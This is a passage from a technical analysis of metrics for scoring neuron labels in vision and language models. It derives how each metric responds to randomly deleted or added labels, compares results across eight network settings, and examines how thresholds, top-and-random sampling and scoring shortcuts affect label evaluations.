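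$$r = \frac{n\,TP - n_a n_c}{\sqrt{n_a n_c\,(n-n_a)(n-n_c)}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $n$ gives

$$r = \frac{TP - n_a n_c/n}{\sqrt{n_a n_c\,(1-n_a/n)(1-n_c/n)}}.$$

As true negatives come to outnumber everything else, the fractions with $n$ underneath shrink to zero. What remains is

$$r \to \frac{TP}{\sqrt{n_a n_c}} = \sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{precision}}.$$

Crall (2023) proved this limit in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* and had a computer check the proof. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is another name for phi. Ecologists already knew the result from comparing where species occur. They wanted a measure of how often two meadow flowers grow together that would not change when someone added survey sites in swamps, where neither grows. Those sites are the true negatives.

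True negatives matter so little because Pearson correlation uses each value's distance from the average. In the example with a million inputs, both averages are 0.001. Before any labels change, each of the 1,000 true positives adds $0.999^2$ to the numerator, about 998 in total. Each of the 999,000 true negatives adds only $0.001^2$, about 1 in total.

Recall is 0.5 and precision is 1 in the missing labels test, while recall is 1 and precision is 0.5 in the extra labels test. Their product is 0.5 in both tests, so for a rare concept the correlation drops from 1 to about $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.707$. Rescaling halves this drop of 0.293, which gives the −0.146 that the table approaches at low frequencies.

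The exact values at any frequency come from putting the ideal neuron's counts into the formula for phi:

$$r_{\text{missing}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}}, \qquad r_{\text{extra}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-2\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Both are below 0.707 at every frequency up to one half, so the rescaled fall is always more than 0.146. The fall is larger for more common concepts, as it is for accuracy, but for rare concepts it approaches 0.146 rather than zero.

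These expressions also hold for graded activations and imperfect labels. Random deletions and additions do not depend on the unit's activations, and the covariance calculation shows that they multiply *any* starting correlation by these same factors, apart from sampling noise. In the earlier example of a unit active on 2,000 inputs with a label covering only 100, doubling the labels raises IoU but lowers Pearson correlation from 0.101 to 0.071. A poor starting label makes the absolute fall smaller, but the correlation still falls as long as it was originally positive.

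Cosine similarity reaches the square root without any limit. For vectors of zeros and ones, the sum of products is $TP$, and the two squared lengths are $TP+FN$ and $TP+FP$, so

$$\cos(a,c) = \frac{TP}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(TP+FP)}} = \sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{precision}}$$

exactly. It falls from 1 to 0.707 in both tests at every frequency.

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) also recommends phi over AUC, for binary classifiers in general. MCC is another name for phi.

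### Spearman correlation and tied ranks

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks, yet it fails both tests because of how it ranks tied values. Almost all of an ideal neuron's activations are tied. At a frequency of 0.1 per cent, 99.9 per cent of its activations and 99.9 per cent of the concept values are 0.

Spearman correlation usually gives tied inputs the average of the ranks they occupy. A vector of zeros and ones then has only two different ranks, and replacing 0 and 1 with two other increasing numbers does not change a Pearson correlation. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) derives the same form as Pearson for binary data. With averaged ties, Spearman would fall by about 0.146 on an ideal neuron and pass the test.

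Oikarinen and colleagues rank elements from 1 for the smallest to $n$ for the largest and don't mention averaging the ranks of ties. In the missing labels test at a frequency of 1 per cent, their simulated change is −0.0079. Averaging would give −0.147, so the software must have given tied inputs different ranks. The calculation then mostly compares two arbitrary orderings of inputs that neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept.

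How small this makes the score depends on how the ties are ordered. Safari-Katesari, Samadi and Zaroudi (2020), in *Modeling Count Data via Copulas*, derived a formula for two binary variables that corresponds to ordering ties at random. It simplifies to three times their covariance:

$$\rho = 3\,[P(a=1, c=1) - P(a=1)P(c=1)].$$

A perfect label scores $3\gamma(1-\gamma)$, which is at most 0.75 and drops to 0.27 at a frequency of 10 per cent and 0.003 at 0.1 per cent. When the score is this low, damaging the labels cannot reduce it much. After rescaling, the formula predicts a fall of $0.75\gamma(1-\gamma)$ in the missing labels test and $1.5\gamma^2$ in the extra labels test. At a frequency of 10 per cent, the predicted falls are 0.0675 and 0.015, and the simulated falls are 0.0686 and 0.0238. The poorer match in the extra labels test suggests that the software did not order ties entirely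 at random. The simulated falls still become tiny for rare concepts, as the predicted falls do.

Averaging ties would only partly solve the problem on a real unit. If the unit's activations are all different, they have no ties to average, and the unit can score at most $\sqrt{3\gamma(1-\gamma)}$ even if it ranks every input with the concept above every input without it. For a concept present in 0.1 per cent of inputs, this maximum is 0.055. The order of the remaining 99.9 per cent of activations still affects the score, although the label doesn't specify that order.

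### Inverse AUPRC fails only for very common concepts

AUPRC passes both tests on ideal neurons. When concept values are 0 or 1, it equals $RP + (1-R)\alpha$, where $R$ is recall, $P$ is precision and $\alpha$ is the share of active inputs, which here is $\gamma$. It therefore changes by $-(1-\gamma)/2$ in the missing labels test and by −0.5 in the extra labels test. For any concept present in at most half of the inputs, it falls by at least 0.25 in each test.

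Inverse AUPRC swaps the roles of unit and concept. For an ideal neuron it equals $PR + (1-P)\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of inputs labelled with the concept after the change. Deleting labels leaves $P$ at 1 and lowers the score to 0.5. In the extra labels test $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 1 and $\beta$ is $2\gamma$, which gives

$$0.5 + 0.5\times 2\gamma = 0.5 + \gamma.$$

The score changes by $-(0.5-\gamma)$. This change is −0.49 for a concept present in 1 per cent of inputs, −0.4 at 10 per cent, and −0.001 at 49.9 per cent, which is right at the margin. In the simulation, 48 per cent of runs at that last frequency counted as falls, compared with 100 per cent at the other four frequencies.

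The cause is the opposite of the one that makes accuracy fail. When a concept is present in half of the inputs, doubling its labels marks nearly every input as positive, so even a detector that guesses is right nearly all the time. This failure occurs only in a narrow range of frequencies, since at 45 per cent the score would already fall by 0.05.

### A definition of passing without a fixed margin

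The margin of 0.001 decides where balanced accuracy starts to fail, but it does not decide whether it fails. The margin-free definition that Oikarinen and colleagues suggest for ideal neurons makes this precise. A metric passes a test if

$$\exists\,\epsilon > 0 \ \text{ such that } \ \Delta s(\gamma) < -\epsilon \ \text{ for all } \gamma > 0.$$

The score must fall by more than a single positive margin $\epsilon$ at every frequency $\gamma$, and $\epsilon$ must be chosen before $\gamma$. (In the extra labels test, $\gamma$ can only go up to one half.) Accuracy falls by some positive amount at each frequency, but that is not enough.

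F1 passes with any margin below 1/3, and IoU with any margin below 0.5. Accuracy cannot pass with any margin, because a concept whose frequency is below the margin lowers accuracy by less than the margin in both tests. Balanced accuracy fails the extra labels test for the same reason.

The expressions above extend the proof to metrics for which Oikarinen and colleagues had no formula. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity pass with any margin below 0.146, and AUPRC passes with any margin below 0.25 for concepts present in up to half of the inputs. Inverse AUPRC fails because the drop in its score in the extra labels test approaches zero as the concept's frequency approaches one half.

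## Which metrics passed and failed on real networks

Real units have graded activations, and even a correct label rarely fits them exactly, so Oikarinen and colleagues also ran both tests on more than 5,000 units from image and language models. Most metrics did about as well as the calculations suggest for ideal neurons, which have a perfect label and only two possible activations. The results for a few metrics vary widely from one network to another.

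### The eight settings

Each setting combines a network, a dataset and a type of unit.

| Setting | Network | Units |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet outputs | ViT-B/16 | 1,400 output units, about 400 of them for superclasses |
| ImageNet hidden units | ResNet-50 | 2,048 neurons near the end of the network |
| Places365 outputs | ResNet-18 | 365 output neurons |
| Places365 hidden units | ResNet-18 | 512 neurons near the end of the network |
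| CUB200 concept neurons | Concept bottleneck model | 112 neurons, one for each concept |
| CUB200 probes | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 112 linear probes, one for each concept |
| GPT-2 small outputs | GPT-2 small | 500 output neurons, one for each token |
| GPT-2 XL outputs | GPT-2 XL | 500 output neurons, one for each token |

Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. CUB200 contains photographs of birds, with annotations for details such as wing colour. A concept bottleneck model first predicts these details, using one neuron for each, and then uses them to predict the species. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, trained to detect one concept. The probes here use activations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

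The GPT-2 language models have an output neuron for every possible next token. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the neurons for the 500 most common tokens so that each neuron would have enough positive labels in a sample of 204,800 tokens.

In six of the settings, training gave each unit a known target, which serves as its correct label. The units do not always match their targets. The concept neurons agree with the CUB200 annotations 96.75 per cent of the time, and the probes 89.76 per cent. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a unit that never activated would agree 95 per cent of the time on a concept present in 5 per cent of the images. The two hidden-unit settings have no such targets, so Oikarinen and colleagues had to choose the labels themselves.

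The binarisation threshold also differs between settings. For the hidden units it is always the top 0.5 per cent of activations. In the other six settings, Oikarinen and colleagues tuned it separately for each metric on a random 5 per cent of the units and ran the tests on the rest. In each CUB200 setting, that 5 per cent was only five or six units.

### Average results

The table gives each metric's decrease accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight settings. A metric passes if both averages are above 90. "T&R" stands for top-and-random sampling, in which the score uses only 50 inputs, half from the unit's strongest activations and half chosen at random.

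| Metric | Missing labels test | Extra labels test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 | 95.6 | Borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9 | 58.8 | Borderline |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | Fails missing labels |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 99.5 | Fails missing labels |
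| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 100.0 | Fails missing labels |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | 59.8 | 99.3 | Fails missing labels |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fails extra labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 | Fails extra labels |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | Fails extra labels |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64.0 | 49.2 | Fails both |
| Pearson correlation (T&R) | 87.8 | 60.3 | Fails both |
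| Spearman correlation (T&R) | 80.0 | 59.8 | Fails both |

Oikarinen and colleagues list Pearson correlation with top-and-random sampling as failing only the extra labels test. By their 90 per cent rule, it also narrowly fails the missing labels test, because it scored 69 and 75 per cent on the two GPT-2 models.

The reported averages for inverse balanced accuracy do not match the detailed results. The metric's eight figures for the missing labels test average 59.3 per cent, not the reported 64.2, and those for the extra labels test average 99.7, not 99.5. Neither difference affects the result.

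The two borderline metrics are inverse AUPRC and WPMI. Inverse AUPRC passes on real units but fails on ideal neurons whose concept is present in about half of the inputs. WPMI passes on ideal neurons, but whether it passes on real units depends on its settings.

Some of the failing metrics are in regular use, and replacing them can change which labels look best. *LINE* (2026) proposes a method for labelling the neurons of vision models, using a search that favours labels with a high AUC and MAD. Its AUC is the metric this report calls inverse AUC, and both it and MAD fail the missing labels test. For the labels the method found, both scores were only weakly related to Pearson correlation. A simpler version of the method, limited to a fixed vocabulary, sometimes found labels with a higher Pearson correlation than the full version did. These results show that a good score on a failing metric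 does not guarantee a good score on a passing one such as Pearson correlation, though they do not show which labels were right.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested several harmonic means of two metrics on the ImageNet outputs and hidden units. The mean of balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy passed both tests in both settings, though it scored only 90.8 per cent in the missing labels test on the hidden units. The mean of precision and balanced accuracy scored only 64.4 per cent in the missing labels test on the hidden units, although it passes on ideal neurons at every frequency, so passing on ideal neurons does not guarantee passing on real ones.

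### Why 46 per cent is not half a pass

Precision's 45.7 per cent in the missing labels test reflects chance, because randomly deleting labels does not change precision on average. Oikarinen and colleagues showed this on the ImageNet outputs by repeating the tests with 1, 3, 10 and 100 random draws per unit and averaging the change in score over the draws before checking whether the score fell.

| Metric | Test | 1 draw | 3 draws | 10 draws | 100 draws |
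|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | missing | 47.1 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | missing | 46.5 | 43.8 | 42.4 | 34.4 |
| Recall | missing | 97.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| IoU | missing | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| Accuracy | extra | 61.5 | 61.9 | 64.7 | 66.5 |

Averaging over more draws reduces the effect of chance, so if a score tends to fall by more than the margin, its decrease accuracy should rise towards 100 per cent, as it does for recall and IoU. Recall reaches 100 per cent with three draws because a unit's few active inputs are very unlikely to all keep their labels in all three draws.

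The share of falls for precision moves in the opposite direction, as it should if the expected change in precision is zero. In the earlier example of a unit with a precision of 0.80 and 100 labelled inputs, one random deletion typically moves precision by about 0.04. The margin of 0.001 is tiny by comparison, so just under half of the draws count as falls. The average of 100 draws typically moves by only 0.004. The margin is a quarter of that, and about 40 per cent of such averages would count as falls, close to the 38.8 per cent in the table. With 10,000 draws, the share would be below 1 per cent.

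Inverse balanced accuracy falls when precision falls. For a rare concept, it is roughly the average of precision and a number that stays close to 1, so most of its change in this test comes from precision.

In both tests, no metric moved from one side of the 90 per cent threshold to the other as the number of draws increased. One draw per unit was therefore enough to decide which metrics pass on the ImageNet outputs, the only setting in which Oikarinen and colleagues made this comparison.

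### Differences between settings

Some averages do not resemble the result in any single setting. For example, accuracy's 23.8 per cent in the missing labels test is the average of two high figures and six close to zero. The next table gives the results in each setting for metrics that vary a lot.

| Setting | IoU, missing | AUPRC, missing | Accuracy, missing | Balanced accuracy, extra | WPMI, extra | Inverse AUPRC, extra |
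|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet outputs | 95.3 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| ImageNet hidden units | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Places365 outputs | 56.8 | 84.4 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Places365 hidden units | 99.8 | 97.1 | 0.0 | 65.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CUB200 concept neurons | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.9 | 100.0 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| CUB200 probes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
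| GPT-2 small outputs | 99.2 | 91.2 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 XL outputs | 97.9 | 93.7 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

In the missing labels test, IoU and F1 both fell on only 56.8 per cent of the Places365 output units, not much better than chance, while AUPRC fell on 84.4 per cent. Because of this one setting, all three metrics fail the stricter rule on the project page of Oikarinen and colleagues, although the page lists them as passing.

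The exception is large, but it occurs in only one of the eight settings. In the other seven, IoU averages 98.9 per cent on the missing labels test. It also reaches 99.8 per cent on the hidden units of the same network with the same images, so neither the network nor the dataset can fully explain the exception. The likely cause is a tuned threshold so strict that only a handful of images counted as active. The result still matters to anyone who uses IoU or F1, because the tuning procedure that led to it was reasonable.

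Balanced accuracy, which fails overall, passes both tests on the Places365 outputs. If the images are spread evenly over the 365 classes, each class covers about 0.27 per cent of them. Doubling the labels then lowers an ideal neuron's balanced accuracy by about 0.0014, just above the margin of 0.001. For an ImageNet class, the drop is about 0.0005, which is below the margin. The better result on Places365 comes from its smaller number of classes, so it is little evidence about the quality of the metric.

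**GPT-2 outputs.** Concepts can be rare even among the most common tokens. In the extra labels test, accuracy falls by roughly the frequency of the concept. It fell by more than 0.001 on about 17 per cent of the GPT-2 units, so only about one in six of the 500 tokens made up more than 0.1 per cent of the text.

Most metrics pass on CUB200 because Oikarinen and colleagues kept only common concepts, those present in at least 5 per cent of the images. Under the 90 per cent rule, 14 of the 18 metrics pass both tests on the concept neurons and 12 pass both on the probes. Recall and precision fail even on this dataset. In the other six settings, four to seven metrics pass.

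The two CUB200 settings make several failing metrics look better on average than they usually are. In the missing labels test, for example, the MAD score decreases for more than 95 per cent of the CUB200 units. In each of the other six settings, it decreases for between 45 and 50 per cent of units, as would be expected if the score did not change systematically. The averages weight all eight settings equally, so the two CUB200 settings make up a quarter of each average even though they contain only about 4 per cent of the units.

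Inverse AUPRC performs worse on common concepts, as expected from the calculations for ideal neurons. It scored 73.8 per cent on the CUB200 probes, its only result below 90 per cent in either test.

### WPMI depends on its penalty

WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) ranges from 0 to 100 per cent in the extra labels test. The likely reason is $\lambda$, which sets the penalty for common concepts. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used it to write labels. For a description $d$ and the set $E$ of inputs that most strongly activate the unit, they computed

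$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the formula discourages ordinary words such as "the", which leads to clumsy descriptions, so they used 0.2.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which uses CLIP to label neurons, has different values. $E$ contains the 28 images with the highest activations, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The paper also introduces a variant that gives less weight to lower-ranked images and uses 100 images and a $\lambda$ of 1.

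*CLIP-Dissect* takes $p(d \mid E)$ to be the probability that every image in $E$ shows the concept. This is a product of one probability per image, so its logarithm is a sum. The version used for the label tests similarly sums $\log c_i$ over the active inputs. Adding labels can never reduce this sum, so only the penalty can lower the score in the extra labels test. If $\lambda$ is zero or very small, WPMI fails on every unit, as recall does.

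A $\lambda$ at or near zero would explain the 0 per cent results on the Places365 outputs and both GPT-2 models. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned such settings on a few units, choosing the values that best separated correct labels from incorrect ones. That criterion does not guarantee a penalty large enough to pass the extra labels test.

WPMI can give opposite results on the same network. Its score fell on 99.7 per cent of the ImageNet outputs in the main experiment, but on none of the 1,000 single-class outputs in a separate experiment that tested only those. Single-class outputs make up about 70 per cent of the units in the main experiment, so the difference must come from the metric's settings, not the units. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using WPMI because it is hard to know in advance which settings will work.

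When labels are either 0 or 1, the software has to replace each 0 with some small positive number, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. That number also affects the score.

### The hidden units' labels were chosen by IoU

For the 2,560 hidden units, the "correct" label is the class or superclass with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues also labelled units this way, and Yan and colleagues define neuron labelling in general as choosing the candidate with the highest similarity score. This is a sensible way to label a neuron, but it makes the test circular when IoU is one of the metrics under test. The label was chosen because it had the highest IoU, so it is not very surprising that IoU falls after random damage.

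The objection matters less for the missing labels test, where IoU falls on average for any label that overlaps with the unit's activity. It is stronger for the extra labels test, where IoU falls on average only if it starts above $FN/TN$, the odds that an added label will land on an active input. Only 0.5 per cent of inputs count as active for these units, so for most labels the odds are at most about 0.005. Bau and colleagues required an IoU above 0.04, eight times as high, to call a unit a concept detector. The highest IoU among hundreds of classes and superclasses will nearly always be above 0.005. IoU was therefore almost certain to pass the extra labels test on the hidden units, so its result of 100 per cent in both settings is little evidence in its favour. The same applies to F1.

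The hidden units are a fairer test of Pearson correlation because it wasn't used to choose their labels. The correlation fell on every hidden unit in both tests.

The other six settings are free of this circularity because their labels come from the targets used in training. Leaving out the hidden units does not change which metrics pass on average, but it lowers the missing labels result to 91.6 per cent for F1 and 91.5 per cent for IoU. The Places365 outputs bring both close to the limit. Pearson correlation still averages 99.2 per cent.

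Researchers mostly want labels for hidden units, whose function they do not know. Results from those six settings may not apply to hidden units, because a neuron trained to detect one named class may behave differently. Repeating the hidden-unit tests with labels chosen by Pearson correlation, or chosen on a separate set of images, would show how much choosing labels by IoU affects the results.

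## How thresholds, sampling and generated data change the result

A metric that passes both the missing labels test and the extra labels test can fail them if researchers build the two vectors differently. IoU and F1 depend on how many activations count as active. Pearson correlation needs no threshold, but it fails the extra labels test on a small, selected set of inputs. When the concept labels come from generated images, the metrics that pass both tests become hard to use.

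### Too few active inputs

Suppose 100 images contain a concept, and the threshold is so strict that only a neuron's top 10 activations count as active, all of them on images with the concept. This gives 10 true positives, 90 false positives (images with the concept where the neuron doesn't count as active) and no false negatives. IoU is 10/100, or 0.10. Precision is also 0.10, because its formula differs from IoU's only in leaving out false negatives, and here there are none.

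Deleting half the labels leaves about 5 true positives, 45 false positives and 5 false negatives. Recall halves, but IoU falls only from 0.10 to 5/55, or 0.09, because false positives make up most of its denominator and the deletion halves them too. A single random draw can easily miss this fall. IoU rises in 37 per cent of draws. For example, it rises to about 0.13 if 7 of the 10 active images keep their labels.

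The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, again with 100 labelled images, including all the active ones. The last two columns give the percentage of draws in which each score falls by more than the standard margin of 0.001.

| Active images | IoU before | IoU after, on average | IoU falls | AUPRC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 51 | 81 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.065 | 55 | 86 |
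| 10 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 61 | 91 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 78 | 98 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.333 | over 99 | over 99 |

If every active input contains the concept, deleting half the concept's labels at random multiplies IoU by about $1/(1+IoU)$. A score of 0.50 falls by a third, while a score of 0.10 falls by 9 per cent. With $m$ active inputs, the number that keep their label typically varies by about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of its expected value, or 32 per cent for 10 active inputs.

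Unlike precision, IoU falls on average here, so the fall shows up more reliably with more data. With 100 active images and 1,000 labelled ones, IoU again starts at 0.10, but it falls in about 80 per cent of draws. With 1,000 active images and 10,000 labelled ones, it falls in more than 99 per cent.

This may explain why IoU did badly on the Places365 output neurons, where its score fell on 56.8 per cent of units, compared with 84.4 per cent for AUPRC. Both figures are close to those in the row for 7 active images, if each class has about 100 images in the probing dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the threshold to separate correct labels from incorrect ones, and a very strict threshold can do that well. If a neuron's top 7 images all show the right kind of scene, the correct label has an IoU of 0.07 and every other class has an IoU of 0. The correct label therefore ranks first, but its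 IoU barely changes when half the labels are removed.

The explanation remains a conjecture, because Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tuning without listing the thresholds it selected. These could be checked in their released code. Repeating the test with more draws per unit would also help. In the example with 10 active images, averaging the change over 10 draws should raise the share of falls from 61 to about 78 per cent, and over 100 draws to about 99 per cent. If IoU did not systematically fall on these neurons, the share would shrink instead, as it did for precision on the ImageNet outputs.

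### Too many active inputs

A threshold can also be too loose. Suppose that a share $\gamma$ of inputs contains the concept and a larger share $\alpha$ counts as active, including every input with the concept. IoU is then $\gamma/\alpha$. The odds that an added label lands on an active input are $(\alpha-\gamma)/(1-\alpha)$. As in the general condition for IoU, added labels raise the score on average if these odds exceed it, which simplifies to

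$$\alpha^2 > \gamma.$$

For a concept present in 0.1 per cent of inputs, any threshold above 3.2 per cent meets this condition. With $\alpha = 0.05$, doubling the labels raises IoU from 0.0200 to 0.0206, so IoU fails the extra labels test. At that threshold, 98 per cent of the active inputs do not contain the concept, so the label no longer describes the binarised unit well, and the failure is not strictly a flaw in the metric.

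This did not happen in any of the eight settings, where IoU fell on at least 98.8 per cent of units in the extra labels test. But it shows why a single threshold cannot suit every unit. A threshold of 0.5 per cent suits a concept present in about 0.5 per cent of inputs. For a concept present in 5 per cent of inputs, the same threshold limits IoU to 0.10, even if the unit ranks every input with the concept above every input without it.

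### Scoring a label on 50 inputs

Having a language model predict a unit's activation on every token of a large dataset takes a lot of compute. When OpenAI researchers labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, they scored each label on a few of the passages that activated the neuron most strongly and a few random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used a version of this top-and-random sampling, drawing 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent of activations and 25 from the whole dataset.

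If an ideal neuron's concept is present in at least 1 per cent of inputs, its 25 strongest inputs all contain the concept. The missing labels test removes the labels from about half of these 25 inputs, and the correlation falls every time.

In the extra labels test, these 25 inputs already have labels and cannot gain false ones. Only the 25 random inputs can. Each of them lacks the concept with probability $1-\gamma$ and then gains a false label with probability $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the overall probability is $\gamma$. The chance that at least one false label lands in the sample is therefore

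$$1-(1-\gamma)^{25}.$$

A single false label in the sample lowers the score noticeably, for instance from a correlation of 1 to 0.96 when none of the random inputs contains the concept. If no false label lands in the sample, the correlation stays at 1. The formula should therefore predict the decrease accuracy, and its predictions closely match Oikarinen and colleagues' simulations.

| Concept frequency | Formula | Simulation |
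|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The formula is only approximate in the last two rows. When the concept is present in 0.1 per cent of inputs, half of the top 0.2 per cent are inactive, and these can gain false labels too. Counting them raises the prediction to about 3.7 per cent.

Pearson correlation on the whole dataset fell in every simulated run at all five frequencies, so the failure comes from the sample. Switching to IoU or F1 would not fix it, because a false label cannot affect any metric if its input is not in the sample. Catching at least one false label 90 per cent of the time takes about $2.3/\gamma$ random inputs, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of inputs that contain the concept. A concept present in 1 per cent of inputs needs 230, and one present in 0.1 per cent needs 2,300. A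 concept as rare as the average feature in the smallest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues needs at least 7,700.

Top-and-random correlation also often misses extra labels on real units. Outside the CUB200 settings, it fell on 45 to 51 per cent of units in the extra labels test, whereas the formula predicts only 2.5 per cent for an ImageNet class. The difference is probably because the software picks new random inputs each time it computes the score. This moves a real unit's correlation up or down by chance, while an ideal neuron with a correct label scores 1 on any sample. Averaging over 100 draws raised the share of falls on the ImageNet outputs only to 55 per cent, so extra labels cause little systematic change in the score there. In the two CUB200 settings, where every concept is present in at least 5 per cent of images, the score fell on 93 and 94 per cent of units.

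### Labels that scored well on selected passages

Huang and colleagues showed that labels with very high top-and-random scores can still be inaccurate. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 OpenAI labels for GPT-2 XL that had a correlation of at least 0.8. Each published score came from only 10 passages, 5 with the neuron's strongest activations and 5 chosen at random.

The researchers tested each label on two sets of sentences. The first contained the 20 generated examples that fit the label, and was used to find cases where the label predicts activity but the neuron is inactive. The second came from a large corpus, which they searched for text that activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 then judged whether that text fitted the label. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

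Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50 and average F1 was 0.56. The labels did better than labels paired with random neurons, which had an F1 of 0, but they contained many errors. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

The correlation between F1 and the published score was −0.1. All 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any relationship hard to detect. The result gives no reason to prefer a label scoring 0.95 to one scoring 0.85, but it does not show that low-scoring labels are just as good.

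Huang and colleagues explain the low precision with an example. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". If the test sentences mention the two years equally often, precision is 0.5. The error can show up in the published score only if at least one of the 5 random passages contains "2001". If a share $f$ of all passages contain it, the probability of this is $1-(1-f)^5$, or about $5f$ when $f$ is small. For a word found in one passage in 1,000, the probability is 0.5 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the extra labels test, with 5 random inputs instead of 25.

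Oikarinen and colleagues say that the failure of top-and-random sampling explains the low F1 scores. It can explain the low precision but not the low recall, because a label that is too broad does not lower recall. The low recall may come from the threshold. Huang and colleagues counted any positive activation as active, while the published scores depend mostly on the strongest activations. A neuron that responds strongly to days of the week and weakly to many unrelated words would have low recall under their rule, and a sample of top-activating and random passages would contain few of those weak responses. Huang and colleagues did not report results for a stricter threshold, so it is unclear how much of the low recall the threshold explains.

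### Scoring well without reading the label

Selected passages can also produce a high score that doesn't depend on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons using OpenAI's published passages, activations and GPT-4 simulations. The files list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Without using the label or the text, Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for every other token. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, and scored higher on 287 of the 400 neurons.

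GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this shortcut, and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data. What the rule measures is how much correlation comes from simply telling strong passages from random ones. Chen makes this precise by splitting the correlation into two parts:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_b\sqrt{B\hat B}.$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between real and predicted activations within passages, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' averages. $B$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token its passage's average activation, without identifying which tokens are active, scores exactly $\sqrt{B}$. This score averaged 0.288 on the 400 neurons, well above GPT-4's score.

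Chen's finding is separate from the failure on the extra labels test, but both result from comparing passages that strongly activate a neuron with random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on dogs. The label "animal" fits the passages that activate it most strongly and few of the random ones, so it separates the two groups nearly as well as "dog" does.

Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of generating text. Given the same labels and passages as GPT-4, Jev scored 0.197. Most of its lead over GPT-4 came from differences between passages, where its advantage was 0.027, compared with 0.010 within passages.

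Automated scorers can still make use of a label. Chen cut ordinary text into windows of 64 tokens, with the strongest activation at a random position, and had Jev predict the activations of 49 autoencoder features. The average correlation was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Most of the score, 0.285, came from variation within windows. But about half of the windows were chosen because they activated the feature, so this experiment does not show that the score would detect a label that is too broad.

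### Detection and fuzzing scores

Two other scores are common for autoencoder features because they need only a yes-or-no answer for each example. In *detection*, a language model reads the label and a passage and judges whether any part of the passage fits the label. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit the label. Both scores are usually the balanced accuracy of these answers on a mix of passages that do and do not activate the feature.

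Chen also found a shortcut in the fuzzing data, using the results of 1,001 past fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of a GPT-2 small autoencoder. A typical run has 20 activating examples and 5 non-activating ones. Each activating example is a window of 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so in 91 per cent of them that activation is on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

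The rule's score of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia stores the models' answers but not which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer the version and the random seed. If the marks on the non-activating examples are instead placed at random, the rule scores 0.880 and beats the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. A second rule, which only counts marks, does not depend on the seed. It scores 0.969, since non-activating examples have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9.

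These rules show that the answers can be guessed from how the examples were built, but not that the language models guessed them that way. In a subset of the runs, each model had 16 examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also found no clear evidence that centring the windows changes which features have the highest simulation scores, although that test used only Jev and 49 features. The mark rules cannot be applied to detection, because its passages have no marks.

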